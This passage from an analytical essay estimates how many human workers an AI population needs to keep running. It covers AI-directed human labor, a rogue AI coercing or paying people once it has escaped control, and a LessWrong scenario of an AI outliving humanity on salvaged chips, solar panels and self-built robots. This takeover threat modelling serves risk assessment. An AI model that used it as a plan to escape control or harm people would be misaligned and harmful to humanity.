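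Not every site needs a permanent attendant. If a crew of ten could look after 20 sites by driving between them, the minimum would fall to 50,000 people. Whether that works depends on how long a repair can wait. A quartz mine could stand idle for weeks, but a data center without a spare coolant pump would need a repair within an hour. The number of people also depends on their skills, because a site that always needs both an electrician and a mechanic needs twice as many people as one where a single person can do both jobs.

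Closing sites would also reduce the minimum number of people needed. Infrastructure that served only AI would need far fewer mines and power lines than infrastructure that also supplies households, so the number of sites might fall faster than the amount of work at each one.

The calculation leaves out the people who feed, house and provide medical care for the workers. 20,000 technicians would need farmers, and the farmers would need people to supply fuel and spare parts. Stored food would postpone the problem, but an AI that planned to keep its workers for decades would have to maintain or automate much of what supports them.

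### AI-directed human labor

An AI could also reduce its need for skilled workers by telling unskilled ones what to do. Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labor in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how quickly robots might build more robots. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. The AI could also coordinate large projects and change the plan whenever one team fell behind. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen before robots run factories alone, because it requires better AI but not better machines.

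Using AI to direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, by the note's estimate. AI instructions might make the average worker twice as productive, based on the gap between typical and top workers in the same firm. Better planning might triple a firm's output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Output would double again because people would move into manual work after AI took their office jobs. These factors multiply to 12, rounded in the note to "about 10X".

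Only the first two gains would reduce the number of people needed for the same output. Together they would cut that number by a factor of six, from 20 million workers to about 3.3 million, without any new robots. That is probably too optimistic for infrastructure work, because top firms may owe part of their lead to better equipment, and repair crews spend much of their time traveling or waiting for parts. Forethought describes the note as rough and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions.

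Instructions from an AI should help most where the hard part is knowing what to do. An AI could tell a novice which transceiver to pull out, watch through a camera as the novice cleans it, and decide what to try next. But it could not give the novice an electrician's manual skill, which takes years of practice. In a chip factory, the AI would also have to know the job, and much of that knowledge is undocumented. Still, one worker with an earpiece might fill in for several specialists, so each remote site would need fewer people.

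Cotra asked Lee about an extreme case in which a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces sustain a population of AI systems. He thought such a society could in theory exist a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but would need tens of millions of people. If a thousand people were enough, he argued, the AI could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. This is a good reason to doubt that the last thousand workers would be essential for long, provided that the robots could repair one another.

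A critical gap offers less protection than it seems to, because an AI that lacked a robot for some repair could still use people willing to do it, for pay or out of fear. Lee doubts that people would accept a society in which AI directs human labor, and hopes they wouldn't. But they might not notice at first. Data center technicians already take repair tickets from software, and they can't tell from a ticket whether the server will later serve a company's customers or an AI that has escaped the company's control.

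### Living on salvage

All of these numbers hold only if AI needs something like today's infrastructure. A small population of AI systems might get by on what people left behind. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* presents the usual view in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. It argues that an AI unable to replace all humans remains vulnerable because it needs constant electricity and a few large data centers, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off.

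In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, his LessWrong post about AI that becomes superintelligent very quickly, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a way around this. In his scenario, everyone on Earth dies, but one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann survives on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots it can control remotely. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scrap. Rebuilding a chip industry would take a long time, but Byrnes argued that the AI would have as long as it needed. Solar panels last 30 years, he said, GPUs reportedly last for decades, and the AI could collect more chips from houses and data centers.

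Another commenter had said that such equipment would stop working within weeks or months without human industry. The commenter now replied that the power generators would break down in that time, that the grid would collapse within days, and that the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. The commenter's evidence was two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies, though the grid estimate is close to Una's professional one. Byrnes answered that he had included solar panels so that the AI would not need a grid. Many home systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire.

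The commenter then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could essentially rebuild supply chains from scratch, "painfully and slowly", and so would threaten human survival if its goals conflicted with ours. Earlier in the thread, the commenter had guessed that it would take at least 300 to 3,000 years before an AI without an automated economy could keep producing robots.

Byrnes is probably right that chips would last long enough. At the 9% yearly failure rate that Meta once measured, a stock of a million GPUs would still have 10,000 working after 49 years. An AI could make the chips last longer by running them cool and keeping most of them off until it needed them.

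The computing each robot needs is a bigger problem. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes concedes that the scenario basically fails if controlling each robot takes 10,000 high-end GPUs, but he expects the requirement to be tiny. He gives a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on the algorithm, one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run a human-level AI.

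Today's models are somewhere in between. Playground's figures for the hardest robot tasks work out to $230 of computing per hour, enough to rent about 120 H100 GPUs at the market price Patel used. The real number of chips may be lower, because AI companies charge more than their computing costs them. But 120 H100s can draw 84 kilowatts, far more than the panels on a house supply. The salvage plan would therefore need AI that is more capable and much more efficient than the models that control robots now.

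Building robots from scrap is also unproven. In an older LessWrong thread about the same idea, one participant suspected that each generation would be less reliable and less precise than the last, while the original robot wore out from the work. Another pointed out that an AI might find a thousand robots in a single factory. The AI would inherit millions of industrial robots and tens of thousands of humanoids, so it could start with properly built machines, but it would have to learn to make good replacements before those machines wore out.

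Byrnes suggests making new chips with electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits using a beam of electrons. It is far too slow for commercial mass production, but he considers the machines much easier to build than today's most advanced scanners. An AI could make up for the low speed by filling square kilometers of warehouses with them. He is right that people designed the existing supply chain to be cheap rather than simple. But lithography is only one stage of making a chip, and the AI would also need pure silicon, etching tools and the ability to maintain them.

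If the plan worked, a small group of AI systems would need no people, even while today's AI population still depended on tens of millions. The AI would have to give up nearly all of its computing and rely on a few machines to survive. A participant in the older thread pointed out that it would usually be safer for the AI to wait for companies to automate more of the stack. Another LessWrong commenter guessed that an AI would want at least a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with human-level skills before it killed anyone. That base is much smaller than the current stack, but people would still have to build it first.

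### What a count would have to include

Cotra wants a detailed map of the stack that shows how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AI systems, and how many people could die today without affecting those systems. She would then track the number of people needed as it shrinks. She described this as research somebody could do, and suggested asking how automated TSMC and power production are now. No complete map appears to exist. Binder's task shares come closest, but they describe a hypothetical economy without workers rather than the people who keep AI running today.

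A useful count would need to record, for each site:

- how many hours people spend on each of the four kinds of work;
- how much of that work deployed robots do without help;
- how long computing could continue if the work stopped;
- how quickly an untrained person could do it with an AI's instructions;
- whether somebody has to be on site, and how soon.

Deciding whom to count is hard because most suppliers also serve other customers. The IEA expects data centers to need the equivalent of about 2% of world copper demand by 2030. Assigning AI the same share of the 5,000 workers BHP trained at Escondida would give 100 people, but 100 people could not run the mine as it is. That share measures how much labor AI uses. Cotra wants to know something closer to the smallest crew that could keep enough copper coming, which someone would have to test or model.

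Data center operators could estimate how much work still needs people by starting with their repair tickets, which record many of the times a person had to touch a machine. They would have to add work that never gets a ticket, such as visits by outside contractors and repairs to the robots themselves. Robots create repair jobs, as Amazon found at Shreveport, so counting only the jobs robots took over would make a site look less dependent on people than it is.
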